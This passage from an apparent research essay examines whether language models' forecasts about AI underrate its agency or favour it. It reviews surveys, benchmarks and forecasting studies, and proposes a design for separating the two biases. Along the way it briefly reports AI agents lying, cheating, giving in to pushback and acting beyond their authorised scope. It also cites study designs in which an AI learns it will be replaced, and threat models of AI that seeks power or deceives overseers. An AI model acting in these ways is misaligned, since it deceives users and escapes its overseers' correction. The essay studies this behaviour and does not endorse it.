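The salary result is especially easy to misread, because high pay for AI engineers is compatible with AI that depends heavily on people. A model might expect high salaries because it assumes that AI systems will always need many skilled people to build, direct and correct them, while a model that expected AI to develop and run itself might predict lower demand for AI engineers. The completion result is ambiguous in the same way.

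A model could therefore overrate AI's importance and underrate its agency at the same time, by picturing future AI as a very powerful tool. Self-effacing training is fairly consistent with this combination. OpenAI's rules call the assistant a tool, and a model can learn that description while also learning from its training text that AI is the most valuable technology of the age. The combination would be less likely in a model that was also trained to play down AI's importance.

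Suppose such a model forecasts that in 2029 AI will do 40% of accountancy work, and that a system will be able to work for two hours before a person has to step in. In fact AI does 25% of the work, but a system can run for a week without help. The overestimate and the underestimate can't cancel out, because they concern different quantities. A government that relied on these forecasts would prepare for more automation than occurs, and would underestimate how much of it happens without supervision.

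Trying to correct a model's bias in favour of AI could make some of its forecasts worse. An analyst who knew only about that bias might lower all of the model's forecasts about AI, including the one for how long a system can work alone, which was already too low. Whether any current model both favours AI and underrates its autonomy is unknown. Trabelsi and colleagues didn't ask about autonomy, and Kim and colleagues asked much smaller models about minds. To find out, researchers would need to measure both biases in the same model, and they could adapt the matched comparisons used for salaries to questions about agency.

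## What models say when asked about the future of AI

Nobody appears to have asked many models how independently future AI systems will act. The largest survey of models' views on the future of AI, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk took the question word for word from the 2023 survey of AI researchers whose dates for human-level machines appear in the RAND report, so the models' answers can be compared with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered it.

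### A median of 10%

Kauk queried the models on 6 November 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models. The models couldn't search the web. Each answer included a probability, a 90% confidence range for that probability, a most likely cause chosen from a list of four, and a short explanation. Kauk asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it reasons before answering, and averaged the results. The figures below are for each model's default setting.

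| Who answered | Median | Mean | Middle 90% of answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | 10.0% | 10.2% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 4.6 points |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 5% | 16.2% | 0% to 70% | 23.0 points |

The models agreed with one another far more than the researchers did. This difference is slightly exaggerated because each model's score is an average of five runs, while each researcher answered only once. But a rough calculation from the reliability figures Kauk reports suggests single model answers would still have a standard deviation of only about 6 points.

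More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at a price of $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% at $16. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for capability. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, though their estimates were no higher or lower. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points for those released later.

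More reasoning had little effect on the central estimate. It mainly raised the top of the range, which was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum setting than at the medium setting.

Of the answers, 88% gave loss of control over AI as the cause, and another 10% gave competition that pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems. About 1% cited accidents and poor safety practices within organisations, and almost none cited people using AI maliciously.

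### Higher or lower than the researchers?

The models' median is twice the researchers' median, but their mean is 6 percentage points below the researchers' mean. The researchers' mean is far above their median because a minority of them gave very high probabilities. For example, five people who answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, the same as the researchers' figures.

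Which average is the better standard depends on the model's task. If the task is to report what a typical researcher thinks, the answer should be 5%. If the task is to give equal weight to every researcher's probability, the answer should be 16.2%. An answer of 10% is between the two, so the comparison doesn't clearly show whether the models downplay the danger or exaggerate it.

The choice of people to compare models with matters even more than the choice of average. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began. Those people had chosen to attend, and they answered a slightly altered question by picking from ranges, more than two years after the researchers answered. They are not a suitable standard for models, but the researchers' answers are also limited, because they date from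 2023 and the models have learned from later text.

### Weak evidence against downplaying

The models' answers about causes are hard to reconcile with a blanket refusal to consider agentic AI. Kauk's description of loss of control includes AI systems that seek power, drift from their original goals or deceive the people overseeing them. Malicious use, in which people use AI to do harm, would have been a more natural choice for a model that could treat AI only as a tool, but the models almost never chose it.

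The models also answered readily, giving valid answers to 3,220 of 3,330 queries. Of the 110 failures, 70 were technical. The models showed little sign of the evasiveness and low numbers expected from models that treat AI agency as unsafe content, though other questions could still produce this behavior.

However, the models had to assume that the catastrophe had occurred and then choose its cause. A model can rate an event as almost impossible and still pick its most likely cause. The 88% is also a share of answers, not a probability. A model that attributed 40% of the risk to loss of control and 20% to each of the other causes would pick loss of control every time. The prompt also supplied the idea of agentic AI, because it described this option as the difficulty of controlling "agents far more intelligent than humans".

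The 10% figure says even less about agency. Suppose, for simplicity, that AI can cause such a catastrophe only if it becomes highly agentic. Then:

P(catastrophe) = P(highly agentic AI) × P(catastrophe, given highly agentic AI)

| Hypothetical model | Chance of highly agentic AI | Chance of catastrophe if it exists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 10% |

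Model B forecasts much less agency than model A does, but both would give the same answer to Kauk's question. The question also has no deadline, so a model that predicts highly agentic AI in 2035 and one that predicts it in 2095 could both answer 10%.

The models may have repeated published estimates instead of working out their own. The question and the researchers' answers are public, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of human writing, shaped by alignment training. That writing includes many estimates by well-known people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of 50% from both Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano, and quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe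 at 10% to 25%. The small effect of reasoning fits this explanation, because thinking for longer wouldn't change a memorised number.

If the models were repeating a familiar number instead of weighing possible futures themselves, the survey is a poor test for downplaying. Few people have published estimates of how likely an AI system is to complete a company's annual audit without help by 2029, so a model would have to rely more on its own reasoning to answer that question.

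Kauk's data also can't isolate the effect of post-training, since the survey covered only models meant for chat, following instructions or reasoning. Comparing models by release date is a weak substitute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved away from categorical denials of consciousness, so if those denials had lowered estimates of risk, newer models might be expected to give higher ones. Newer models didn't give higher estimates, but OpenAI and Anthropic are only two of the 33 developers, and the rules on goals changed less than the rules on consciousness, at least at OpenAI.

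More expensive models may give higher estimates because they are more capable and less prone to downplay what AI could do, or just because they have memorized more of the literature on AI risk. Asking the same models about the length of tasks that AI will complete would help distinguish these explanations, especially if the questions were new. If the more expensive models also gave higher answers to those questions, memorization of published risk estimates would be a less likely explanation.

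### Attitudes to artificial general intelligence

A model can predict that AI will be dangerous and still express enthusiasm about it. *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis* (Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa, 2025) compared models' and people's attitudes to artificial general intelligence. It tested seven models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, between 29 December 2023 and 1 January 2024. A journal published the work in April 2026, but the results are for models that are now nearly three years old.

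The 39 questions covered excitement, trust, safety, jobs, ethical use and the likelihood that such AI would come to dominate. On a scale from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), the models averaged 3.77 and the human respondents 2.97. Even Bard, the least positive model at 3.32, was more positive than any of the three human samples. Those samples had 337 people in total, mostly from Serbia. Two samples came from university networks, and the third, which averaged 3.09, came from an international community of futurists.

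This looks like pro-AI favouritism, but a positive attitude could also come from expecting AI to have little agency. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence to remain an obedient tool has less reason to fear that it will dominate people, and more reason to feel comfortable with it. A single average can't distinguish that person from one who expects very independent AI and welcomes it. Researchers would have to analyse the questions about control and dominance separately.

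Bojić and colleagues also suggest that developers' interests may have influenced the answers, since GPT-4 was the most positive model and OpenAI's stated mission is to build this kind of AI for everyone's benefit. In *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values*, Bojić recalls a student observing that commercial models seemed more favourable than open ones, but stresses that the study didn't demonstrate deliberate manipulation.

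The scores don't support the student's observation. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Bard averaged 3.74, while the open models Mistral-7B, Llama 2 and Mixtral averaged 3.86. Mistral AI made both Mistral-7B, which scored 4.11, and Mixtral, which scored 3.52. Mistral-7B almost matched GPT-4, the model the researchers contrast with Mixtral. Differences in training between models seem to matter at least as much as who sells them.

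### Predictions and stories in the models' own words

Fixed scales and lists of causes limit what a model can say about AI. Softcoded's *The Next Big Thing is Me*, an informal test from July 2026, left the subject open. It gave six models a long selection of history and asked each what humanity's next great leap would be. One version of the history covered achievements such as vaccines and electrification, another covered disasters such as Chernobyl, and a third mixed the two. None of the three versions mentioned AI.

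Most of the models usually predicted AI anyway. In nearly half of its answers, GPT predicted that AI agents would be everywhere and become "general-purpose cognitive infrastructure". It made the same prediction whether the history was of achievements or disasters, but for different reasons. After the achievements it compared AI to electrification and the internet, and after the disasters to asbestos and leaded petrol. Gemini named AI in barely a fifth of its answers and was more likely to predict things like crops that make their own fertiliser.

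GPT's phrase illustrates how a model can describe AI as very important without being clear about its agency. "Agents" implies systems that act, whereas "infrastructure" implies something that people use, like a power grid. The test can only serve as an illustration, because the essay gives few counts and asking for a great leap invites a bold answer about technology. The writer is also guessing at explanations, such as that heavy training left GPT with little imagination.

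Scenarios could reveal more about how models represent AI, because a scenario's writer must decide who does what. "The firm used AI to renegotiate its contracts" makes AI a tool, while "The AI spent three weeks renegotiating the firm's contracts" makes it an actor. A reader could also record who sets the goal in each scenario, who notices problems and how long the AI works before a person steps in. No large study appears to have done this for scenarios about future AI, though researchers have developed useful parts of the method.

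One of these is a two-by-two design that Keavney proposed in *Are misaligned LLMs acting out sci-fi stories*. A model would receive a situation, such as an AI system learning that its owners will replace it, in either dramatic or plain language. It would then either write a science-fiction story or predict realistically what would happen:

| | Dramatic wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Write a story | Story, dramatic | Story, plain |
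| Predict what will happen | Prediction, dramatic | Prediction, plain |

Keavney asked whether fiction about rebellious machines makes models misbehave, and later ran a preliminary test with ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers could use the same design to study agency by counting independent actions instead of bad ones. Suppose a model writes stories in which AI runs a company for a year, but predicts in plain language that AI will only draft the company's emails. The model can clearly describe agentic AI, so its low prediction must have another cause. Training may have made it reluctant to predict agentic AI, or it may be correctly treating fiction as exaggerated. If dramatic wording alone made the model predict more agentic AI, its forecasts would depend on style as well as evidence.

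Researchers would also need a baseline for the AI characters. *Experimental Narratives* (2023) provides a human one by comparing 80 stories by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 250 that people wrote from identical prompts, although people's ideas about AI also come partly from fiction. Models have general habits as writers, so a second baseline should be other characters in their own stories. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined 11,800 stories that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote about 236 countries. A model whose stories favour stability might write about a cautious, obedient AI assistant for the same reason that it writes about a cautious, obedient clerk. The AI characters would suggest a particular view of AI only if they differed from the other characters.

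### Asking about "you" or about "AI systems"

A model's answer can also depend on whether it is asked about itself or about AI agents in general. The best evidence comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), which compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they actually did. The study used nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, and nine sets of tests that covered, among other things, giving in when a user pushes back, lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking rules while working as an agent. The researchers asked the models how often "you" would do something and how often "capable AI agents in general" would.

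When given only a description of the situation, the models underestimated their own harmful behaviour by about 19 percentage points on average, and by 42 points in one set of tests. Across the different ways of asking, estimates of harmful behaviour were about 15 points lower for "you" than for AI agents in general. Asking about agents in general removed most of the underestimate, but it didn't always help. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that neither it nor a capable AI assistant would ever abandon a correct answer under pushback.

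The models were more willing to attribute bad behaviour to other systems than to themselves, which counts against the idea that whatever a model learns to say about itself automatically extends to all AI. Kaiser and Enderby's models, by contrast, denied that language models in general are conscious at least as firmly as they denied their own consciousness. Models may therefore extend denials about their nature to other AI more readily than denials about their behaviour.

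But saying "I would never lie" is flattering rather than self-effacing. Lying and cheating are faults, so a model can deny them without describing itself as weak. The ability to finish a month-long project is a strength, so a flattering bias might *raise* a model's estimate of its own agency, while a habit of modesty might lower it. Blandfort and Pawar didn't ask about the length of projects or about future systems.

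Kauk's question was about "future AI advances", not about the model answering it, so this flattering bias should have influenced the survey less. An analyst can take the same precaution by asking what "the best AI systems" will do in 2029, and can then ask the same question about "future versions of you". If a model's forecast is much lower for its own successors than for comparable systems from other developers, its trained description of itself may be affecting its expectations.

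Switching a prompt from "you" to the third person won't necessarily have the same effect on every model. *ABHBench* (2026), a test of moral decisions, includes situations in which an android can choose to shoot. It compared the choices models preferred when prompts began "You are an android" and when prompts described the android in the third person. The change made some models more likely to choose shooting and others less likely. These were choices, not forecasts, but they are a reason to test both wordings on each model instead of applying one correction to all.

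Kauk raises the more hopeful possibility that AI systems are beginning to understand what they can do, in which case recent models' estimates in the survey would rest partly on self-knowledge and not only on human writing. But in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, a model that saw the exact test questions predicted its own behaviour no better when asked about itself than when asked about AI agents in general. The correlations with its actual behaviour were 0.24 and 0.28 respectively, where 1 would be perfect. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour slightly better, at 0.35. Frontier models were better than smaller ones at predicting how AI assistants behave, but not at identifying which tendencies were their own.

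## Model forecasts compared with what happened

The largest test of language models' forecasts against actual events covers science in general. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Scientific Progress with Artificial Intelligence*, collected 4,760 scientific advances that became public between January 2024 and March 2026, and asked six models whether and when each would happen. The models did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen. On average, they dated the advances between 4.9 and 35.9 months too late.

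This result is weak evidence that models downplay AI. About a quarter of the advances were in AI, but the models also predicted advances in chemistry and physics too late, and the way the researchers chose the questions would have made even an unbiased forecaster look late.

### Whether an advance will happen

The CUSP test draws on papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, widely read AI papers, and AI benchmark leaderboards. One question asks whether, by October 2025, a film one micrometre thick will reduce electromagnetic interference by about 70 decibels. The correct answer is yes, because a paper in *Nature* reported it that month. The researchers also altered the claims to create versions that the papers didn't support. For this question, they raised the figure to 75 decibels, which makes the correct answer no.

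The table shows how often each model answered yes to the real claims, its accuracy when real and altered claims count equally, and its average error on dates.

| Model | Knowledge cut-off | Said yes to real claims | Accuracy | Average date error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 64% | 52% | +17.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | 27% | 48% | +15.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | 47% | 48% | +17.9 |
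| GPT-OSS-20B | June 2024 | 18% | 48% | +27.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 93% | 51% | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 19% | 48% | +35.9 |

Most of the models tended to favour one answer. Llama said yes to nearly everything, including about nine in ten of the altered claims. GPT-OSS and GPT-4o usually said no, whether the claim was real or altered, and they did so on questions from all the sciences. A researcher who asked only about AI could easily mistake this habit for a low opinion of AI. Braun found a similar tendency to say no when he gave models tasks based on legal texts.

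Accuracy near 50% is also not as bad as it sounds. Few physicists could have said in advance that a film would reach 70 decibels but not 75. The researchers checked each altered claim only against the original paper, so another laboratory may have achieved some of the results they marked as false. The models did much better at choosing which of four techniques later produced an advance. They were right 43% to 82% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

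### Why the dates were late

All six models gave dates that were too late on average. Llama was the least late, but this was probably luck, because its answers clustered around the middle of 2025 and the average true date happened to be February 2025.

The forecasts were late partly because some questions were about events that had already happened when the models were trained. In a subset of 500 questions, 377 were about advances made before GPT-5.4's knowledge cut-off. One published question asks by which date "in the future" an AI system will reach 21.6% on a hard exam, which happened in June 2025. A model that has data up to August 2025 and takes "in the future" literally must give a later date. If GPT-5.4 had read every question this way, its forecasts would have been at least six months late on average, even without any pessimism.

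The choice of events in CUSP is a more general problem, because every date question is about an advance that had happened by March 2026. The test leaves out advances that experts expected by then but that still haven't arrived, which are the cases where a forecaster would have been too early.

If a forecaster knows that four research projects will succeed one per year over the next four years, but not in what order, the best single forecast for each project is the average, 2.5 years.

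| Project | Succeeds after | Forecast | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 year | 2.5 years | +1.5 |
| B | 2 years | 2.5 years | +0.5 |
| C | 3 years | 2.5 years | −0.5 |
| D | 4 years | 2.5 years | −1.5 |

Over all four projects the errors average zero, so the forecaster is unbiased. But a researcher who builds a test after two years can include only projects A and B, whose forecasts were a year too late on average. The forecaster looks biased because the test leaves out the two forecasts that were too early, since projects C and D haven't succeeded yet.

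The same thing would happen in CUSP, where even GPT-4o, the model with the earliest training cut-off, had only 29 months between that cut-off and the last event. We can't tell how much of the lateness this explains without knowing which advances are missing. It probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4o's lateness, since the model's average predicted date was February 2028, but it means the average error can't be used as a measure of bias.

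Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the questions before anyone knows the outcomes and then scoring all of them. For example, they can ask how high a benchmark score will be on a certain date, because that question will have an answer whether progress is fast or slow.

The models' dates also didn't always match their other answers. Wu and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 whether an AI system below a certain size would reach set scores on three benchmarks by August 2025, including one for repairing software and one for using tools while talking to customers. Its answer was yes, with 70% confidence, but when they asked for the date, its answer was July 2026. A system that met the conditions, GLM-4.5, appeared in August 2025, so the yes-or-no answer was right and the date was 11 months late. A researcher could therefore call the model accurate or pessimistic depending on which question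 they asked.

### AI compared with the other sciences

If training models to deny their own agency made them predict events later than they happened, the effect should be largest in forecasts about AI, because that training gives them no reason to predict slow progress in a field like chemistry.

Wu and colleagues scored each date by how many months it was off in either direction:

score = e^(−0.1 × months off)

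An exact answer scores 1, and an answer ten months off scores about 0.37. The table gives the average score over the six models. The last column converts each average into months of error, and the real average error is at least this large.

| Field | Average score | Months off, at least |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.46 | 7.7 |
| Medicine | 0.29 | 12.6 |
| Biology | 0.26 | 13.3 |
| Physics | 0.22 | 15.1 |
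| Chemistry | 0.19 | 16.8 |

The models were much better at predicting the dates of advances in AI than in the other fields. Within AI, the papers on agent-based systems were among the easiest, with an average score of 0.60. If the models especially underrated agentic AI, these papers should have been among the hardest. But there were only about 16 of them, and some may have little to do with AI acting independently.

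This counts against a large bias specific to AI but doesn't rule out a small one. The dates of AI advances may be easier to predict, because benchmark scores rise fairly steadily and researchers publish quickly, so without a bias the models might have scored 0.55 on AI instead of 0.46. The scores also don't show whether the predicted dates were too early or too late, and Wu and colleagues don't report this separately for each field. Finding a small bias would take a comparison that removes the effect of the models' general caution.

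The researchers compared GPT-4o with people on 100 advances in AI. Both received the same evidence, and people skipped any question whose answer they recognised. People scored 0.65 on dates, compared with 0.54 for GPT-4o, and answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5%. But people answered after many of the events had happened. Even those who didn't recognise a particular advance knew roughly how fast AI had moved since 2024, while GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023.

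### People also underestimate AI

Human forecasters of AI progress are a useful control group because nobody has trained them to deny having goals. If they make the same errors as models, training models to deny goals and feelings isn't needed to explain those errors.

The research organisation Epoch AI and two other groups reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI developments in 2025. The questions were fixed in advance, so the survey avoids the selection problem in CUSP. Most respondents worked on AI or studied it, and they expected fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

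| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
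| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |

Five of the six forecasts were too low, though two of those were very close. OSWorld is one of the more relevant benchmarks for agency because the AI has to operate a computer through several steps. The median forecast for it was 12.6 points too low. If people this enthusiastic about AI can be that far off, a similar error by a model doesn't need a special explanation, such as being trained to deny goals and feelings.

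The respondents' reasons also didn't concern whether AI has a will. Some underestimated Cybench scores because they didn't extend the existing trend, and others because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that might alarm regulators. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores partly because they expected companies to work hard on that benchmark.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 65% chance that the rating for model autonomy, which covers abilities such as avoiding shutdown and self-improvement, would rise from low to medium, and it did. The median forecast of a higher rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks was only 30%, but that rating rose too. The respondents doubted that models could give non-experts much help with such weapons. Epoch AI points to another study in which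 biology experts and people with strong forecasting records made the same mistake.

People don't always err on the low side, though. The survey's respondents thought that about 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared collective forecasts on the forecasting website Metaculus with what happened. On average, the forecasts were too high by 25 percentage points on 16 technology questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and too low by 8 points on eight resolved later. These samples are very small, and technology includes much more than AI, but they show that people have no fixed tendency that a model could have copied. What a model learns from human forecasts may depend on when people wrote them.

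### Working from old data

A knowledge cut-off can make a model's forecast too low even when the model has the trend right. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete unaided doubles every six months, and a model's training data end when the figure is two hours. A year later, a user asks what the figure will be in another year. The right answer is 32 hours, because that date is two years, or four doublings, after the cut-off. A model that overlooks the year since its cut-off would count only two doublings and answer 8 hours.

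A model that accounts for today's date and extends the trend will predict 32 hours. A model that treats two hours as the current figure will allow for only two doublings and predict eight hours, a quarter of the right answer. If the user asks when AI will reach 32 hours, this second model's forecast will be exactly one year late because its data is a year old.

The lateness in CUSP doesn't fit this pattern neatly. Llama and GPT-4o have the oldest data of the six models, but Llama's forecasts were the least late and GPT-4o's were the most late. Wu and colleagues also let three models search the web for pages published before their cut-offs, which didn't improve their date scores for later events much. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.24 to 0.31, Claude's from 0.27 to 0.28 and DeepSeek R1's from 0.35 to 0.43. GPT-5.4 reached 0.75 when it could search without a date limit, but it could then find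 reports of the advance itself.

Recent news can inform a model about events it missed, but it can also make its forecasts less accurate. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models 150 questions from prediction markets about events in the first seven months of 2025. They then repeated the test with up to ten news extracts per question, all from before the question was written. The news improved all four models' accuracy on finance. On technology, it lowered accuracy for three models, while GPT-5 stayed at 68%.

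Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on technology fell from 68% to 52%, but with 25 questions per subject, that is a difference of only four questions. The individual mistakes are more informative. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China wouldn't exceed 150%, then changed its mind after reading headlines about a possible rise above that level. Another question was about when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme. After reading the news, the model took MATS to mean the Mid-America Trucking Show. An analyst who gives a model recent news about AI agents could therefore replace an outdated forecast with one based on rumours.

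Respondents in the human survey underestimated AI revenue partly because they were given an outdated starting figure, but mostly because they underestimated growth. The survey gave the three AI companies' combined yearly revenue rate as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure was several months old. Epoch AI estimates that the rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling that estimate would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. A researcher could separate these two sources of error in a model's forecast by giving the model the current figure and measuring how much error remains.

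### Forecasts that start from the current record

In the second part of their study, Wu and colleagues told the six models the best scores on several benchmarks as of April 2026 and asked them to forecast the best scores at three later dates. One benchmark was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many academic subjects. The record in April was 56.8% without tools such as web search and 64.7% with them.

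| Model | October 2026, no tools | October 2026, with tools | October 2027, no tools | October 2027, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 71% | 68% | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 59% | 69.5% | 62% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 71% | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68% | 75% | 70% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 68% | 68% | 78% |

GPT-OSS gave the highest forecasts for October 2026, although it had dated past advances more than two years too late on average. A model can look pessimistic on one kind of question and optimistic on another. DeepSeek R1 also predicted that the record without tools would be 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later, which is impossible because a record can't fall.

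The October 2026 forecasts are now due to be checked against the published scores. The models' forecasts for another science test, GPQA Diamond, will be weaker evidence about bias because the record was already 94.6% in April. All six models predicted between 95.2% and 96.5% for October, and since the maximum score is 100%, no forecast could be more than about five points too low. Both tests mainly measure how well a system answers academic questions, which has little to do with agency.

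One question in this part of the study is much closer to agency because it concerns OSWorld-Verified, which measures how well AI agents carry out tasks on a computer. The researchers told the models that the record in April 2026 was 79.6% and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all six models had predicted.

This looks like the best evidence so far that models underrate agentic AI, because the models had the current record and the task involves acting. But the event was only a month away, so a forecast could be years too late but at most a month too early. Even a careful forecaster who considered that summer the most likely time would have been late. This is also only one question, and the six answers to it may not be independent.

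### When models make the same mistakes

Averaging forecasts from different models cancels much of the error if the models err independently, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. Six late answers are also stronger evidence than one if the errors are independent.

Spiro put 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.77 on average, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. It was 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models act almost like a single forecaster, and that asking all three is barely better than asking one.

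The correlation exaggerates how alike the models are, because all of their errors depend on the same outcomes. When an unexpected event happens, every forecaster has a large negative error, even if they have nothing else in common. Imagine two people who toss separate coins to choose between 30% and 70% for each question, when half of the events happen. Their forecasts are unrelated, but the correlation between their errors is:

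variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of forecasts) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86

A correlation of 0.77 can therefore arise without any shared way of thinking. The direction of the errors is better evidence that the models have something in common. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The overestimate was largest on technology questions, at 25 points, almost exactly the human error on such questions before ChatGPT. Across five subjects, the models' pattern of errors closely matched the earlier human pattern. This fits Spiro's view that models learned these errors from human writing, though five subjects are too few to be sure.

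The models Karkar and Chopra tested did well and poorly on the same subjects. Without the news extracts, all four got 84% or 88% of the geopolitical questions right, and none got more than 56% of the finance questions right. Karkar and Chopra didn't measure correlations between the models.

Spiro's result is in the opposite direction to what downplaying would produce. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which overestimated how likely events were on Metaculus but predicted only 19% of the real advances in CUSP. The choice of questions may explain some of this. A forecaster who stays near 50% will look too optimistic on a set where most events don't happen, and too pessimistic on a set containing only events that did. A model's average error on one set of questions is therefore a poor guide to whether it overrates or underrates AI.

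### Outcomes that measure agency

Most of the outcomes in these studies are weak evidence of how independently AI acts. Revenue can grow because people use AI as a tool, and a model can pass an exam without carrying out a plan. The most widely used measure of behavioural agency is the time horizon published by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

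In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR has since measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least reliable for the most capable systems, which matter most to forecasters.

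A system with a horizon of 214 minutes fails half of the tasks of that length, and the tasks may be tidier than real work. The figure therefore doesn't mean that a company can leave the system alone for three and a half hours.

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) examined 62 AI systems and found METR horizons for only 26, none of them open-weight. Measured growth also depends on the version of the test. From seven systems measured with both versions 1.0 and 1.1, Costa estimates that each doubling of the horizon on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If a model correctly predicted eightfold growth (three doublings) on the old version, growth on the new version would be about 3.6 doublings, or twelvefold, and the forecast would look a third too low. Because the estimate comes from only seven systems, the real distortion could be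 much smaller or larger. Either way, a forecasting question has to name the version that will be used to score it.

OSWorld and RE-Bench can fill some of the gaps, although Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench's tasks are much cleaner than real research. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases in which AI agents acted beyond their authorised scope. Researchers could ask a forecaster how often this will happen, but the counts depend heavily on what companies detect and choose to publish.

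Few of the scored forecasts measure anything close to agency. Both people and models underestimated how well AI agents would do on computer tasks, but they answered different questions, so the results can't show whether the models' error was larger. If a model trained to deny its own agency gave lower forecasts than people with the same information, that would be stronger evidence than any of these results, though the model could also be giving low forecasts because it is cautious about everything.

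## How to tell the two biases apart

Suppose a model predicts that AI agents will finish 40% of a set of month-long projects without help, and they finish 49%. Self-effacement could explain why the forecast was 9 percentage points too low, but so could caution about every subject or out-of-date training data. Even favouritism towards AI could be the cause, if the model presents AI as a harmless tool because machines that act alone alarm people.

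Even an accurate forecast can come from a biased model, because two opposite biases can cancel out. To find the cause of an error, a researcher needs several kinds of forecast from the same model, on questions where the rival explanations predict different errors.

### Four kinds of question

One way to tell the two biases apart is to ask a model about the agency and value of both AI and a matched subject that isn't AI. For example, the questions could be about month-long software projects that some clients give to AI agents and others give to human contractors.

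| | Agency | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | What share of projects will they finish without human help? | What share of their clients will pay for them again? |
| Human contractors | What share of projects will they finish without the client's help? | What share of their clients will hire them again? |

The researcher would write many sets like this one, in fields such as accounting and translation, and average the signed errors in each cell. The contractors should match the AI agents in type of project, latest success rate and recent improvement. Few contractors improve as fast as AI does, though groups of trainees may come close.

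Assume that three things influence the forecasts. General caution changes every forecast by C points, favouritism changes forecasts about AI by F points, and self-effacement lowers forecasts of AI agency by S points. With the invented values C = −5, F = +8 and S = 12, the average errors are:

| | Agency | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents | C + F − S = −9 | C + F = +3 |
| Human contractors | C = −5 | C = −5 |

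The researcher sees only the four errors, but can recover F from the two value cells and S from the two AI cells:

F = +3 − (−5) = 8

S = +3 − (−9) = 12

A real model may also treat agency questions differently whoever they are about, for instance because "without help" makes any task sound difficult. Subtracting the gap between the contractors' two cells removes that effect:

S = (AI value − AI agency) − (contractor value − contractor agency) = 12 − 0 = 12

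Now suppose F and S are both 8. The error for AI agency is then −5, the same as for contractors, so a researcher who asked only about agency would conclude that the model treats AI like everything else. The favouritism shows up in the value questions, where the error is +3 for AI and −5 for contractors.

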